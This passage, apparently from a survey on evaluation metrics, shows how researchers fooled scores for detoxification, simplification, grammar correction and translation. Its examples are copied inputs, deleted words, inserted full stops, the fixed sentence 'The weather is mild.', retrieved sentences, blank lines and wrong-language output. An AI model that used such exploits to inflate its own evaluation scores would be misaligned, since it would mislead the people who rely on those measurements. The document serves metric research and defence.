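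They fitted these thresholds to 300 pairs of outputs that annotators had compared, drawn from two datasets. Thresholds from one dataset may not suit another. Pang points out that style accuracy might range from 0.4 to 0.6 across the systems tested on one dataset and from 0.8 to 0.9 on another. He recommends fitting the thresholds separately for each task, which requires new human judgments.

### Detoxification: copying and deleting words

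Multiplying the scores for each sentence stops a program from scoring well by mixing two kinds of bad output, but the product is still unreliable if the individual scores are. Two competitions tested this on a larger scale with text detoxification, a kind of style transfer in which a program rewrites rude sentences politely. The organizers included a baseline that copies its input unchanged and a program named Delete that removes every word on a list of offensive terms.

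*Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024) describes the first competition, which covered nine languages. The organizers scored each output by multiplying a classifier's estimate that it was not toxic, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of input and output, and chrF, which measures letter overlap, here with a human rewrite. They then averaged these scores. For the final ranking, human annotators rated a sample of 100 sentences per language.

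Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, added six languages and revised all three terms, each of which now uses the human rewrites. They trained a language model on earlier human ratings and used it in place of the annotators. The ranks in the next table leave out the human rewrites.

| Evaluation | Copy | Delete | Best system |
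|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, automatic, nine languages | 0.126 (35th of 35) | 0.302 (24th) | 0.523 |
| 2024, human, nine languages | not rated | 0.560 (12th of 20) | 0.774 |
| 2025, automatic, the same nine languages | 0.475 (20th of 20) | 0.536 (18th) | 0.685 |
| 2025, automatic, six new languages | 0.482 (18th of 20) | 0.510 (15th) | 0.643 |
| 2025, model as judge, the same nine languages | 0.432 (20th of 20) | 0.558 (18th) | 0.812 |

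The copy finished last or nearly last every time, so the per-sentence product worked as intended. But the copy's automatic score rose from a quarter of the best system's in 2024 to more than two-thirds in 2025 on the same languages. In English, it rose from 0.061 to 0.353. Most of the rise probably comes from the new toxicity term, which gives 0 to an output that is more toxic than its input. A copy is exactly as toxic as its input, so it avoids this penalty. English copies averaged 0.533 on the term.

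In Amharic, the copy tied for fifth place in 2025 with 0.461, ahead of the overall winner (0.446). One of the entries it tied with also matches the copy on every separate score, so that team's program probably returned its Amharic inputs unchanged.

The results for Delete show a different weakness. In 2024, human annotators placed it higher than the automatic score did, even among the twenty entries that received both kinds of score (12th instead of 16th). In English, however, they placed it last. The clearest contrast is with a team called cake, which prompted a large language model with examples:

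| English outputs, 2024 | Automatic similarity | Human similarity | Automatic total | Human total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.956 | 0.630 | 0.447 | 0.470 |
| Team cake | 0.790 | 0.940 | 0.408 | 0.907 |

Among the English entries that people rated, Delete had the highest automatic similarity score and the lowest human similarity score. Removing a single word changes the embedding little, even though that word may have been essential to the meaning. For example, "You are an idiot" becomes the meaningless "You are an". Team cake's rewrites changed more of the wording, which lowered their similarity and chrF scores, but annotators ranked them first in English, ahead even of the human rewrites. No rule for combining the terms could have corrected this, because the similarity term itself ranked the entries in the wrong order.

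The human evaluation could also be exploited. Annotators saw the input and the output and chose the more offensive one, and the organizers scored "neither" as 0.5. The organizers also gave full marks for fluency to any output at least as fluent as its input. A perfect copy should therefore get 0.5 for style, 1 for similarity and 1 for fluency. Its overall score would be 0.5, which would have beaten Delete in English.

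Something close to this did happen in Chinese, where one team changed almost nothing. Its outputs had an automatic similarity of 0.999 to the inputs, and its automatic score was 0.069, the same as the copy baseline's. The annotators' ratings gave it 0.374, higher than five of the other 17 Chinese entries. The annotators correctly judged the outputs to be as offensive as the inputs, but the rating scale gives half marks when nothing has changed. The model that judged the 2025 competition learned from these ratings, and it also gives copies 0.5 for style.

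Dementieva and colleagues warn that some teams in 2024 tuned their programs to the public automatic score. The damage seems to have been limited. The team with the best automatic score used the competition's own style and similarity models to choose among its candidate outputs, and still came second in the human ranking. Another team used the toxicity classifier as a reward in reinforcement learning and came third with the English annotators. Teams can evidently use these parts of the score to improve real systems, if the systems are reasonable to begin with.

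### Text simplification: lowering the grade with a full stop

Text simplification is also a kind of style transfer, in which a program rewrites a sentence so that more people can understand it. Researchers often measured the target style with a formula instead of a classifier. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

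A lower grade means easier text. Researchers fitted the formula in 1975 to the reading comprehension of 531 members of the US Navy on passages from training manuals. Those passages were competent human writing, in which short words and sentences tend to go with easy reading. A program's output may not be competent, and the formula doesn't account for grammar, meaning or the input.

"The government postponed the vote until next week" has eight words and twelve syllables, so its grade is 0.39 × 8 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59, or 5.23. The table compares a real simplification with three useless outputs.

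| Output | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government postponed the vote until next week. (input) | 8 | 1.50 | 5.23 |
| The government put off the vote until next week. | 9 | 1.33 | 3.65 |
| The government postponed the. Vote until next week. | 4 | 1.50 | 3.67 |
| The the postponed the. Vote until next week. | 4 | 1.25 | 0.72 |
| Go. | 1 | 1.00 | −3.40 |

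A misplaced full stop lowers the grade almost as much as replacing "postponed" with "put off". Also replacing the longest word with "the" brings the sentence below first-grade level. A program that answers every input with "Go." gets the lowest possible grade.

Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, tried edits like these on the outputs of five systems that simplify news articles. They inserted full stops or "the" at random, or replaced words with one or the other, in 10% to 100% of the sentences. They averaged each test over 100 runs. They also computed BLEU and SARI, a metric that compares the words a system added, kept and deleted with those in a human simplification.

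The system with the best BLEU and SARI scores, Dress-Ls, was not the best on grade level:

| Dress-Ls outputs | Grade (lower is better) | BLEU | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 5.02 | 0.237 | 0.363 |
| Random full stop in 10% of sentences | 4.54 | 0.233 | 0.363 |
| Random full stop in every sentence | 1.42 | 0.195 | 0.361 |
| Random full stop and longest word replaced in every sentence | 0.16 | 0.171 | 0.360 |

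Inserting full stops into a tenth of its sentences was enough to put Dress-Ls first on grade level too, ahead of a system that had scored 4.78. Dress-Ls kept its lead on the other two metrics. Even removing the longest word from every sentence and adding a stray full stop to each lowered SARI by only 0.003.

Reporting BLEU and SARI next to the grade gives limited protection, although both use references. BLEU falls when the damage is widespread, because each stray full stop breaks up several runs of matching words. SARI barely changes, partly because its deletion score was already near its maximum and stayed there. Adding "the" can raise SARI's score for added words, since the human simplification is likely to contain "the" somewhere.

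This matters even when nobody is trying to cheat. Tanprasert and Kauchak note that a system that tends to split sentences will get a better grade whether or not the splits help readers. They advise researchers to stop ranking systems by the formula and instead report its components, such as average sentence length, to describe what each system does.

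## Grammar correction: fixed sentences and wrong edits that outscore real correctors

Copying the input is a weak exploit in grammar correction because the input's errors lower the fluency score, but a program can score well by ignoring the input. In *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2025) built a program that answers every input with "The weather is mild." It outscored ten leading grammar correctors on one of the metrics that agree best with human rankings.

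### Why researchers wanted to do without references

A faulty sentence can usually be corrected in many ways. Islam and Magnani (2021), in *Is this the end of the gold standard?*, give the example "Bigger farming are use more chemical product and substance to feed fish." An editor could shorten this to "Big farms use more chemicals to feed fish" or stay closer to the writer's wording with "Bigger farms are using more chemical products and substances to feed fish."

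The usual reference-based metrics, M² and ERRANT, list the edits a corrector made and count how many match edits in a human reference. A corrector that copies its input unchanged gets the lowest possible score, but a good edit that is missing from the references counts as a mistake. For this reason, *There's No Comparison* (Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault, 2016) proposed the first reference-free metrics for grammar correction.

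The problem grew as correctors began to rewrite sentences more freely. *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi, 2024) introduced SEEDA, a benchmark that measures how well metrics agree with people. Three native speakers ranked corrections from 12 neural systems alongside two sets of human corrections. The table shows how closely each metric's scores for these 14 sets of corrections followed the human ranking.

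| Metric | Uses a reference | Correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| IMPARA | no | 0.932 |
| SOME | no | 0.931 |
| Scribendi | no | 0.611 |
| GLEU | yes | −0.039 |
| M² | yes | −0.239 |
| ERRANT | yes | −0.502 |

The annotators' two favorites were GPT-3.5's output and a set of human corrections that aimed for natural English. Both reword a lot, which lowers their scores on reference-based metrics. Without these two, M² and ERRANT do much better (0.791 and 0.697). Kobayashi and colleagues recommend using SOME or IMPARA in addition to M², which is reasonable if the outputs come from ordinary correctors.

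Their benchmark also had a fifteenth entry, the uncorrected input. The annotators ranked it last by a wide margin, whereas in a 2015 benchmark it had come tenth of 13, ahead of three real correctors. Adding it raised almost every metric's correlation so much that the metrics became hard to tell apart, so Kobayashi and colleagues advise leaving it out. This makes sense for comparing metrics, but it leaves the standard test with no degenerate outputs.

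### SOME: a weighted sum with almost no weight on meaning

Yoshimura, Kaneko and colleagues (2020), in *SOME*, asked annotators to rate 4,221 corrections for grammaticality, fluency and preservation of meaning. They then trained one neural network to predict each rating and combined the three predictions in a weighted sum:

SOME = 0.55 · G(output) + 0.43 · F(output) + 0.02 · M(input, output)

Here G stands for grammaticality, F for fluency and M for meaning. Only M depends on the input, and it carries 2% of the weight.

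The developers chose the 0.02 weight for meaning by trying many combinations of weights, in steps of 0.01, and keeping the one that agreed best with human choices between pairs of corrections. Their explanation for the low weight is that a correction shares most of its words with the input, so the meaning often stays the same whether the correction is good or bad. Used alone, M identified the better of two corrections only 50.4% of the time, close to chance. Its correlation with the human ranking of whole systems was −0.52, perhaps because a system that repairs more errors also changes more words.

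One of their own examples shows how little the meaning rating (M) affects the total. A corrector changed "This will inversely improve the sale of the shop" to "This will definitely improve the sales of the shop." The annotators gave this 3.8 out of 4 for grammaticality, 3.8 for fluency and 1.6 for meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, these ratings become 0.93, 0.93 and 0.20, and the formula combines them into a total of 0.919. A perfect rating for meaning would have raised the total by only 0.016, to 0.935.

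### Scribendi: a vote on each sentence

Islam and Magnani knew of a degenerate output that SOME rewards. For the input "He is going school.", the output "He He He He He He." gets 0.87 from SOME. They designed the Scribendi Score to reject such text without training on human ratings. It gives each output one of three values:

- 1 if the output has lower perplexity than the input and is similar enough to it
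- 0 if the output is identical to the input
- −1 in every other case

The score for a whole system is the sum over all sentences. The perplexity comes from GPT-2, a language model from 2019. An output is similar enough if at least one of two ratios reaches 0.8. One is the Levenshtein distance ratio:

LDR = 1 − (letters inserted + letters deleted) / (length of input + length of output)

where replacing a letter counts as one deletion and one insertion. The other, the token sort ratio, puts the words of both sentences in alphabetical order before comparing them, so that a correction can move words around without penalty.

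Islam and Magnani limited the score to three values because perplexity varies so much between sentences. Adding a missing "s" lowers perplexity from 149 to 81 in one of their examples and from 53 to 44 in another. The two corrections seem equally valuable, and both get a score of 1.

Neither ratio measures meaning. The input "She go to work on Monday." could be correctly changed to "She went to work on Monday." or wrongly changed to "She goes to work on Sunday." Each change takes six single-letter insertions and deletions, so both outputs have an LDR of 1 − 6/52, or 0.885. Both pass the filter, and each gets 1 if GPT-2 assigns it a higher probability than the input.

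Scoring copies as 0 protects the metric against programs that change too little or change things at random. If a change passes both tests with probability p, its expected score is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so a program gains from making the change only if p is greater than one half. But a real corrector is often right to leave a sentence alone, which scores 0, while a program that always finds some change that passes can score 1 even on a sentence without errors.

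Researchers disagree about how well Scribendi works on ordinary outputs. Islam and Magnani reported a correlation of 0.951 with one human ranking. Maeda, Kaneko and Okazaki (*IMPARA*, 2022) tried to reproduce this with their own implementation and got 0.303.

### IMPARA: a quality score behind a similarity filter

Maeda and colleagues trained a metric without human ratings, using pairs of faulty and corrected sentences, which are easier to obtain. From each pair, they made two partial corrections by applying different subsets of the edits. They then estimated each edit's importance from how much the sentence's embedding changes when that edit is left out. In their example, one version corrects "in" to "at" and "Town" to "town,", for a total importance of 0.0223. The other corrects "Town" and the misspelling "offerd", for a total of 0.0257. They trained a neural network, the quality estimator,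 to score the second version higher.

The quality estimator reads only the output. To keep it from rewarding good sentences that have nothing to do with the input, Maeda and colleagues added a similarity filter:

IMPARA = Q(output) if similarity(input, output) > 0.9, and 0 otherwise

Q is the quality estimate, between 0 and 1. The similarity is the cosine between the two sentences' embeddings from BERT, a neural network trained on large amounts of text. The threshold of 0.9 is above the highest similarity they found between any two corrected sentences in CoNLL-2014, a standard collection, so the filter should reject any other sentence from that collection that a program returns. But the collection's test set has only 1,312 sentences, and a program can search a much larger collection.

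### Three programs that beat the real correctors

Goto and colleagues wrote a program to exploit each metric and ran the programs on 4,384 sentences from the BEA-2019 development set, a standard collection of learner English. They compared the programs with ten correctors that other researchers had published in 2024, including the best available at the time. Among these correctors, T5-11B scored highest on SOME and IMPARA, and Chat-LLaMa-2-7B scored highest on Scribendi.

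| System | SOME | Scribendi | IMPARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B | 0.846 | 2,161 | 0.763 |
| Chat-LLaMa-2-7B | 0.843 | 2,200 | 0.753 |
| GECToR-2024 | 0.830 | 1,769 | 0.706 |
| Fixed sentence | **1.013** | −4,384 | 0.000 |
| One word swapped | 0.794 | **4,179** | 0.587 |
| Retrieved sentence | 0.857 | −3,957 | **0.911** |

**SOME.** To find the fixed sentence, they computed the grammaticality and fluency terms for 1,157,370 corrected sentences and took the one with the highest weighted sum. This was "The weather is mild." For the input "You will be interesting in this job?", it scored 1.031 for grammaticality, 1.012 for fluency and 0.431 for meaning. (The networks can predict ratings above the top of the human scale, so scores above 1 are possible.)

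The fixed sentence beat T5-11B by 0.167, while the gap between the best and worst of the ten real correctors was only 0.017. SOME compares outputs on how good they are as English sentences. Most of the correctors' sentences are longer and more complicated than the fixed sentence about the weather, which probably makes it harder for them to reach the top of the fluency scale.

To earn a high Scribendi score, the program hides the first word of the input and uses BERT to predict 64 words that could fill the gap. It tries them in order of probability and keeps the first one that earns a score of 1. If none does, it moves on to the next word in the input. It changed "You will be interesting in this job?" to "What will be interesting in this job?" This lowered the perplexity only from 225.19 to 221.81, but any reduction is enough. The Levenshtein ratio was 0.894, well above the threshold. The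 edit left the original error in place and changed the meaning of the question.

The program returns the input unchanged if no swap works, so it never loses a point. Its total of 4,179 therefore means it found a rewarded swap for 4,179 sentences and left the other 205 unchanged. The best real corrector's total of 2,200 is about half a point per sentence. A corrector would get this if, for example, it changed 60% of the sentences and 92% of its changes passed. The metric can't distinguish such a corrector's caution from a failure to improve anything.

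**IMPARA.** For each input, the program searched 3,574,070 well-formed sentences for the 256 whose embeddings were closest to the input's, then returned the one with the highest IMPARA score. For the question about the job, it returned "I hope it will be a suitable job for me." The similarity was 0.902, just above the threshold, and the quality estimate was 0.935. The returned sentence is about the same topic, but it states a hope instead of asking the writer's question.

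The average of 0.911 implies that at least 91% of the retrieved sentences passed the filter, since the others score 0 and none can score above 1. The threshold failed because the search was larger. One correction for each of the 1,312 test sentences in CoNLL-2014 gives about 860,000 pairs to check for accidental similarity, while the program searched about 15.7 billion pairs of input and candidate.

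Each program did badly on most of the metrics it was not built for. The fixed sentence failed Scribendi's tests on every input and never passed IMPARA's filter. The exception was the retrieved sentences, which also beat all ten correctors on SOME. This makes sense because SOME and IMPARA's quality estimator both reward good English and take little or no account of the input.

Goto and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the SEEDA systems in place of the ten correctors and report similar results.

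### How much weight meaning would need

An obvious repair for SOME is to raise the weight on meaning. To see how far, suppose that a real corrector scores 0.846 on all three terms, so that its total is 0.846 whatever the weights are. Let w be the weight on meaning, and keep the ratio of 55 to 43 between the other two. The fixed sentence averages 1.023 on those two terms and scored 0.431 on meaning in the example, so the two programs tie when

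(1 − w) · 1.023 + w · 0.431 = 0.846

The solution is w = 0.30, fifteen times the actual weight. Real correctors probably score higher on meaning than on the other terms, since they keep most of the input. With 0.95 for meaning and the same total under the current weights, a real corrector would win from a weight of about 0.26. On the other hand, 0.431 is the meaning score for a single input. The published average of 1.013 suggests that "The weather is mild." got a little over 0.5 for meaning on average, which would raise the first estimate to about 0.37. Either way, the weight would have to be at least ten times as large. (Multiplying the terms, as in style transfer, would also work here: the fixed sentence gets 0.45 and the corrector 0.61.)

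A larger weight on meaning also favors copying the input unchanged. As an invented example, suppose that correcting a typical sentence raises the grammaticality and fluency scores by 0.02 but lowers the meaning score by 0.05, because the network scores some repairs as changes of meaning. Correcting then lowers the total whenever w is above 0.29, so a weight of 0.3 would stop the fixed sentence from scoring best but make copying the best policy.

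Giving the meaning score more weight would probably also worsen the agreement with people. Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, plotted SOME's average meaning score against its average fluency score for each SEEDA system and found a strong negative correlation. The more fluent systems, which the annotators liked, tended to get lower meaning scores. Improving how the meaning score is calculated seems more promising than increasing its weight.

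### Averaging ranks over several metrics

Goto and colleagues propose combining the metrics instead, by ranking all systems on each metric and averaging the ranks. Their comparison included 14 systems: the ten correctors, the three programs above, and a fourth program that received undeservedly high scores from most of the scorers built on large language models.

They first averaged over SOME, Scribendi and IMPARA. The table shows ranks derived from the published scores, and tied systems share a rank.

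| System | SOME | Scribendi | IMPARA | Average rank | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Retrieved sentence | 2 | 12 | 1 | 5.0 | 5 |
| One word swapped | 13 | 1 | 12 | 8.7 | 9 |
| ENS-Voting (vote among seven correctors) | 10 | 8 | 9 | 9.0 | 10 |
| Fixed sentence | 1 | 13 | 13 | 9.0 | 10 |
| GECToR-2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10.7 | 12 |

A real corrector now comes first, which is an improvement, but the program that returns retrieved sentences is fifth, ahead of six real correctors. If it had ranked below all ten correctors on SOME, instead of second, its average rank would have been 8.3 and it would have come eighth. The program that returns "The weather is mild." ties with ENS-Voting and beats GECToR-2024 and EditScorer. Goto and colleagues write that the method effectively ranks their programs lower, but this overstates the improvement for these three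 metrics.

Part of the problem is that ranks don't show the size of a difference. On Scribendi, the fixed sentence scored 6,153 points less than GECToR-2024, well over one point per sentence, but ranked only three places lower. Adding a rule to discard any system with a negative Scribendi total would help, because an unchanged copy of the input would have scored higher. This would remove the fixed sentence and the retrieved sentences, but not the one-word swaps.

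Goto and colleagues also tried a version with nine metrics, adding six scorers that prompt a large language model. They compared systems sentence by sentence and computed a rating from the wins and losses, as in chess. *Rethinking Evaluation Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) recommends this procedure because human rankings of correctors are produced the same way. The three programs now took the last three places. The retrieved sentences dropped because all six added scorers ranked them thirteenth. The sentence-by-sentence comparison was not the cause, since they still ranked second on SOME, twelfth on Scribendi and first on IMPARA. The program built to fool the language-model scorers came sixth overall, ahead of five real correctors.

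Averaging is therefore effective against a program when most of the metrics give its outputs low scores, and adding more metrics with the same weakness may make it less effective. Goto and colleagues call averaging a short-term solution. They note that a program might be able to do well on all the metrics, but they did not try to build one. They also say that their methods may not carry over directly to new metrics. To save computation, they ran their main comparison on only the first 400 sentences, although the Scribendi totals cover all 4,384.

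Before publishing, they sent the paper to the developers of the metrics and waited at least 30 days. Developers of all the metrics confirmed within a week that they had received it. The paper doesn't record whether any of them disputed the results or planned a repair. The idea for the paper came from a workshop on fooling metrics at a Japanese conference earlier in 2025. One of the workshop's organizers, Mamoru Komachi, is a co-author of SOME, so at least one developer was already familiar with the subject.

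### A filter that made no difference on the benchmark

One could object that nobody would submit a grammar corrector that returns unrelated sentences about the weather. Sakai, Goto and Watanabe (2025) make a version of this argument in *IMPARA-GED*, where they observe that modern correctors rarely stray far from the input and treat detecting adversarial outputs as a separate research problem. They also wrote the paper on attacks, so they evidently take both problems seriously.

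With the standard BERT model, IMPARA's similarity filter had no effect on SEEDA because every correction in the benchmark passed it. With some other models, the filter did reject corrections, but this usually lowered IMPARA's agreement with human judgments. In one case, a model gave a similarity of only 0.787 to a sentence and its proper correction, which mainly fixed two misspellings. When one of the misspellings was left in, the similarity rose to 0.926. Meanwhile, "I like cats." and "I dislike cats." had a similarity of 0.980.

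ehiMetrick (2025), a team in a competition to find weaknesses in these metrics, found the same kind of error in standard IMPARA. The filter rejected two proper corrections, while unchanged copies of the same inputs passed:

| Error in the input | Proper correction | Similarity of the correction to the input | IMPARA for the correction | IMPARA for a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ciclical" | "cyclical" | 0.892 | 0 | 0.981 |
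| "apoligized her" | "apologized to her" | 0.863 | 0 | 0.112 |

Copying the input is therefore better for some sentences, though it is a poor policy overall. A developer can raise a corrector's IMPARA score by undoing every correction that the filter would reject. BERT splits rare spellings into fragments, which may be why correcting one letter changes the embedding so much. The quality estimator barely penalizes "ciclical".

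The team also asked GPT-4o to paraphrase each input instead of correcting it. The paraphrases scored much lower than the same model's ordinary corrections on ERRANT (0.105 against 0.426), but almost as high on IMPARA (0.805 against 0.814). It is hard to say which metric is right. A good paraphrase may be excellent English with the same meaning, which reference-free metrics are supposed to score highly, but it would be little help to a student who wants to know where the mistakes are.

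Sakai and colleagues removed IMPARA's filter. Their metric, IMPARA-GED, uses only the quality estimator, which they first trained to find errors in text, so it scores a correction without using the input. It agreed with the annotators in 82.9% of SEEDA's sentence-level comparisons, compared with 75.3% for IMPARA, 77.8% for SOME and 81.9% for the best GPT-4 scorer they list.

As with Sentinel-cand in translation, this works because the benchmark contains no unrelated outputs, so the best candidate is usually the one with the fewest errors left. For the same reason, the tuning procedure for SOME gave meaning a weight of 0.02. IMPARA-GED should be easier than IMPARA to exploit with unrelated outputs because it has no filter to reject them. One well-chosen sentence would score well for every input, though Sakai and colleagues did not test this.

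### Metrics from 2025 and 2026

Some newer metrics rely more on the input. Ryu and colleagues trained a metric called SURE on pairs of corrections of the same sentence. Three language models had to agree on which correction was better, and they also judged grammaticality, fluency, faithfulness to the input, and whether each marked error in the input had been repaired. SURE takes the input and output together and learns an overall score alongside the separate ones. Its correlation with SEEDA's sentence-based human ranking of all 14 systems is 0.970, compared with 0.931 for SOME. Its faithfulness and fluency scores are nearly independent, so a corrector can do well on both.

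This design removes the main reason "The weather is mild." beat real correctors on SOME, because a fixed 98% of the overall score no longer depends only on the output. But SURE's training pairs consist of reasonable corrections, so its score for an unrelated sentence is hard to predict. Ryu and colleagues tested SURE's agreement with human judgments but included no degenerate outputs. They also report that judging whether a correction preserves meaning remains difficult on a second collection.

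Other researchers have improved the reference-based metrics. *JELV* (2025) describes a model that judges whether a single edit is valid, which can help score correctors and add missing references automatically. In Ryu and colleagues' comparison, a metric from this line of work reached 0.946 on SEEDA's edit-based ranking of the 14 systems, slightly above SOME's 0.943. *Grammatical Error Correction Evaluation by Optimally Transporting Edit Representation* (2026) also compares edits rather than whole sentences. A fixed sentence unrelated to the input, such as a remark about the weather, would contain hardly any edits that match a reference. This work weakens the original case for reference-free scoring, at least where references exist.

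### Correctors trained on such scores

*Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning* (Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme, 2017) was the first paper to train a neural corrector directly on an evaluation metric, one that uses references. Several later systems use scores from language models.

*Proofread* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a correction feature in Google's phone keyboard. The researchers trained a model on examples, then used reinforcement learning with one of two rewards. For the "global" reward, a language model judged whether the output was a good correction of the input, without a reference. For the "direct" reward, the language model checked the output for grammar errors and compared its meaning with a reference. The researchers measured the results with the same two checks.

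| Model | Grammar errors | Different meaning | Either fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 9.68% | 10.60% | 15.32% |
| Global reward | 6.80% | 11.12% | 14.76% |
| Direct reward | 5.68% | 11.52% | 14.44% |
| Direct reward, kept closer to the original model | 8.88% | 10.96% | 15.24% |

The share of outputs with grammar errors fell by up to two-fifths, while the share with a different meaning rose slightly. This looks like mild meaning drift, and it appeared even with the direct reward, which penalized changes of meaning. Liu and colleagues suggest that meaning is harder to optimize than grammar because it is more subjective. Holding the model closer to its starting point reduced the drift but also removed most of the gain in grammar. Overall, the share of bad outputs fell by less than one percentage point. Since a language model supplied both the reward and the measurements,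 part of the improvement in grammar may consist of learning what that model accepts.

Wu, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation*, used a reference-free metric, RM-EVAL, to steer a corrector without retraining it. RM-EVAL was trained on SEEDA's human preferences and matches them about 84% of the time. As the corrector writes, the method scores several possible continuations by adding the corrector's log-probability for each one to a term that grows with its RM-EVAL score, then picks the continuation with the highest total. The most successful version raised the average RM-EVAL score from 3.02 to 3.53. GPT-5, which had no part in the steering, preferred that version's output to the original corrector's in 64% of comparisons.

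Optimizing a reference-free score can therefore improve a corrector, at least modestly. The first of the two terms probably helps, because a working corrector would assign a very low probability to a remark about the weather as a correction of a question about a job. Goto and colleagues' programs had no such constraint and could return any sentence they found. Wu and colleagues did not separately report whether the steered corrector changed the meaning more often, and no human rated its output.

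Developers can also check the output against known valid corrections. *Harnessing Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) describes a reward of 6 for leaving an error-free sentence alone and about 2 for a valid correction of a faulty one. The penalty is 0.05 for failing to change a faulty sentence and 0.1 for changing a correct one. Under these rules, a model that outputs the same sentence for every input would score almost nothing. Returning every input unchanged would average about 3.0 if half the sentences are free of errors, against 4.0 for a perfect corrector. But a corrector that repairs even a few faulty sentences and leaves the rest unchanged will always score higher than one that only copies.

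## Translation: blank, wrong-language and over-literal outputs

In grammar correction, a sentence about the weather scored higher than real correctors on the SOME metric because 98% of the score did not depend on the input. Translation estimators usually depend more on the source, and on average they score unrelated sentences far below real translations. They are less reliable when the output is in the wrong language or translates an idiom word for word, because these outputs still match the source in some way.

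### Blank lines and unrelated sentences

Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, tested COMET-22, which uses a reference, and its reference-free counterpart COMETKiwi on outputs that were clearly not translations. They took a real system's translations of the 2023 WMT test set, from Online-A, and replaced them with blank lines or with human-written sentences from the previous year's test, in random order. In a last version, they also shuffled the words within each random sentence. The table shows COMETKiwi's average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

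| Output | English to German | English to Chinese | German to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-A | 0.800 | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.787 |
| Blank line | 0.315 | 0.319 | 0.537 | 0.467 |
| Unrelated fluent sentence | 0.333 | 0.341 | 0.447 | 0.391 |
| Unrelated sentence, words shuffled | 0.232 | 0.325 | 0.307 | 0.385 |

The real system, Online-A, easily outscored these outputs in every translation direction, so none of them would win a competition. A blank preserves no meaning and should score 0, but for German into English it got two-thirds of Online-A's score. COMET-22, which uses a reference, gave the same blanks 0.353 and Online-A 0.855.

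Because blanks score high, a system can skip sentences with little effect on its average score. If a German-to-English system left 5% of its outputs blank, its average COMETKiwi score would fall by only about 0.013, compared with 0.040 if blanks scored 0.

A blank output scored higher than the real translation for 8 of the 550 German sentences on COMETKiwi and for 1 of them on COMET-22. A program that chose the output with the highest COMETKiwi score would return nothing for those eight. In the other seven directions that Zouhar and colleagues checked, a blank beat the real translation at most six times in about 1,700 to 2,000 sentences, or twice in 558.

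Researchers suggest that COMET probably saw no blank translations in training, so it never learned to score them 0. They also found that a blank's score varies with the source sentence, the only input that changes. Part of each score therefore appears to be a learned estimate of how hard the source is to translate. This part cancels out when a researcher compares two systems on the same sentences, but not when a developer uses a fixed cut-off to decide which translations to publish.

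A metric can also learn to reward irrelevant features of the output. Average human ratings at WMT rose from 0.721 in 2019 to 0.749 in 2021 as systems improved. Zouhar and colleagues trained a version of COMET on translations that each began with the year of the competition. When they scored one set of test translations with different years attached, the average was 0.737 with "2019" in front and 0.749 with "2021". The released COMET models were not trained on such labels, so adding a year would not raise their scores in this way. The researchers suspect that a translator could gain similarly by making a medical text look like news, but they did not test this.

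Blanks are easy to deal with, since a developer can set their scores to 0 before averaging.

### Text in the wrong language

COMETKiwi computes its score from the source and the translation, and has no input for the language the user requested. Suppose one customer wants an English sentence in Russian, another wants it in Ukrainian, and a program sends both the same Russian translation. COMETKiwi receives the same two texts each time, so it must return the same score. If the score is high for the first customer, as it should be, it is also high for the second, who can't use the translation. More training data would not help, because the inputs would still be identical.

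COMETKiwi does not take the requested language as an input. Online-A's Chinese translations averaged 0.791 on it, and they would average the same whatever language the user had asked for. Zouhar and colleagues therefore left COMETKiwi out of their test of wrong-language output and tested COMET-22, which can at least compare the output with a reference in the right language. They took three translation directions with the same English source and swapped the translations between them.

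| Output | Russian requested | Ukrainian requested | Chinese requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right language | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.862 |
| Russian | – | 0.807 | 0.655 |
| Ukrainian | 0.797 | – | 0.644 |
| Chinese | 0.536 | 0.540 | – |
| Unrelated sentence in the right language | 0.463 | 0.472 | 0.435 |
| Blank line | 0.316 | 0.329 | 0.391 |

The reference helped a lot when the languages were far apart, but very little between Russian and Ukrainian. Producing Russian instead of Ukrainian lowered the score by only 0.025 points. COMET's multilingual embeddings tend to be similar for sentences with the same meaning across languages, so the score barely reflects a switch between two closely related ones.

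Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022), in *ACES*, tested many more metrics. ACES is a collection of 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs, each with a source, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one. A metric passes an example if it scores the good translation higher, and a tie counts as a failure. The result for a set of examples is

τ = (passes − failures) / (passes + failures)

which is 1 if the metric passes every example and −1 if it fails every one. A τ of −0.7 means that it passed 15% of them.

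In the wrong-language examples, the incorrect translation is in a language related to the right one, such as Catalan instead of Spanish or Marathi instead of Hindi. A human wrote the incorrect translation, while the one in the right language comes from a machine and may contain errors. Amrhein and colleagues expected reference-free metrics to score the incorrect one higher because it is probably the better translation apart from its language.

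Moghe, Fazla and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets*, report results for metrics from the 2023 WMT competition. The untranslated examples in the next table include whole copies of the source and sentences with a single untranslated word.

| Metric | Uses a reference | Wrong language | Untranslated | Mistranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
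| chrF | yes | 0.693 | 0.781 | 0.162 |
| BERTScore | yes | 0.551 | 0.771 | 0.318 |
| MetricX-23 | yes | −0.486 | 0.473 | 0.578 |
| COMETKiwi | no | −0.307 | −0.105 | 0.614 |
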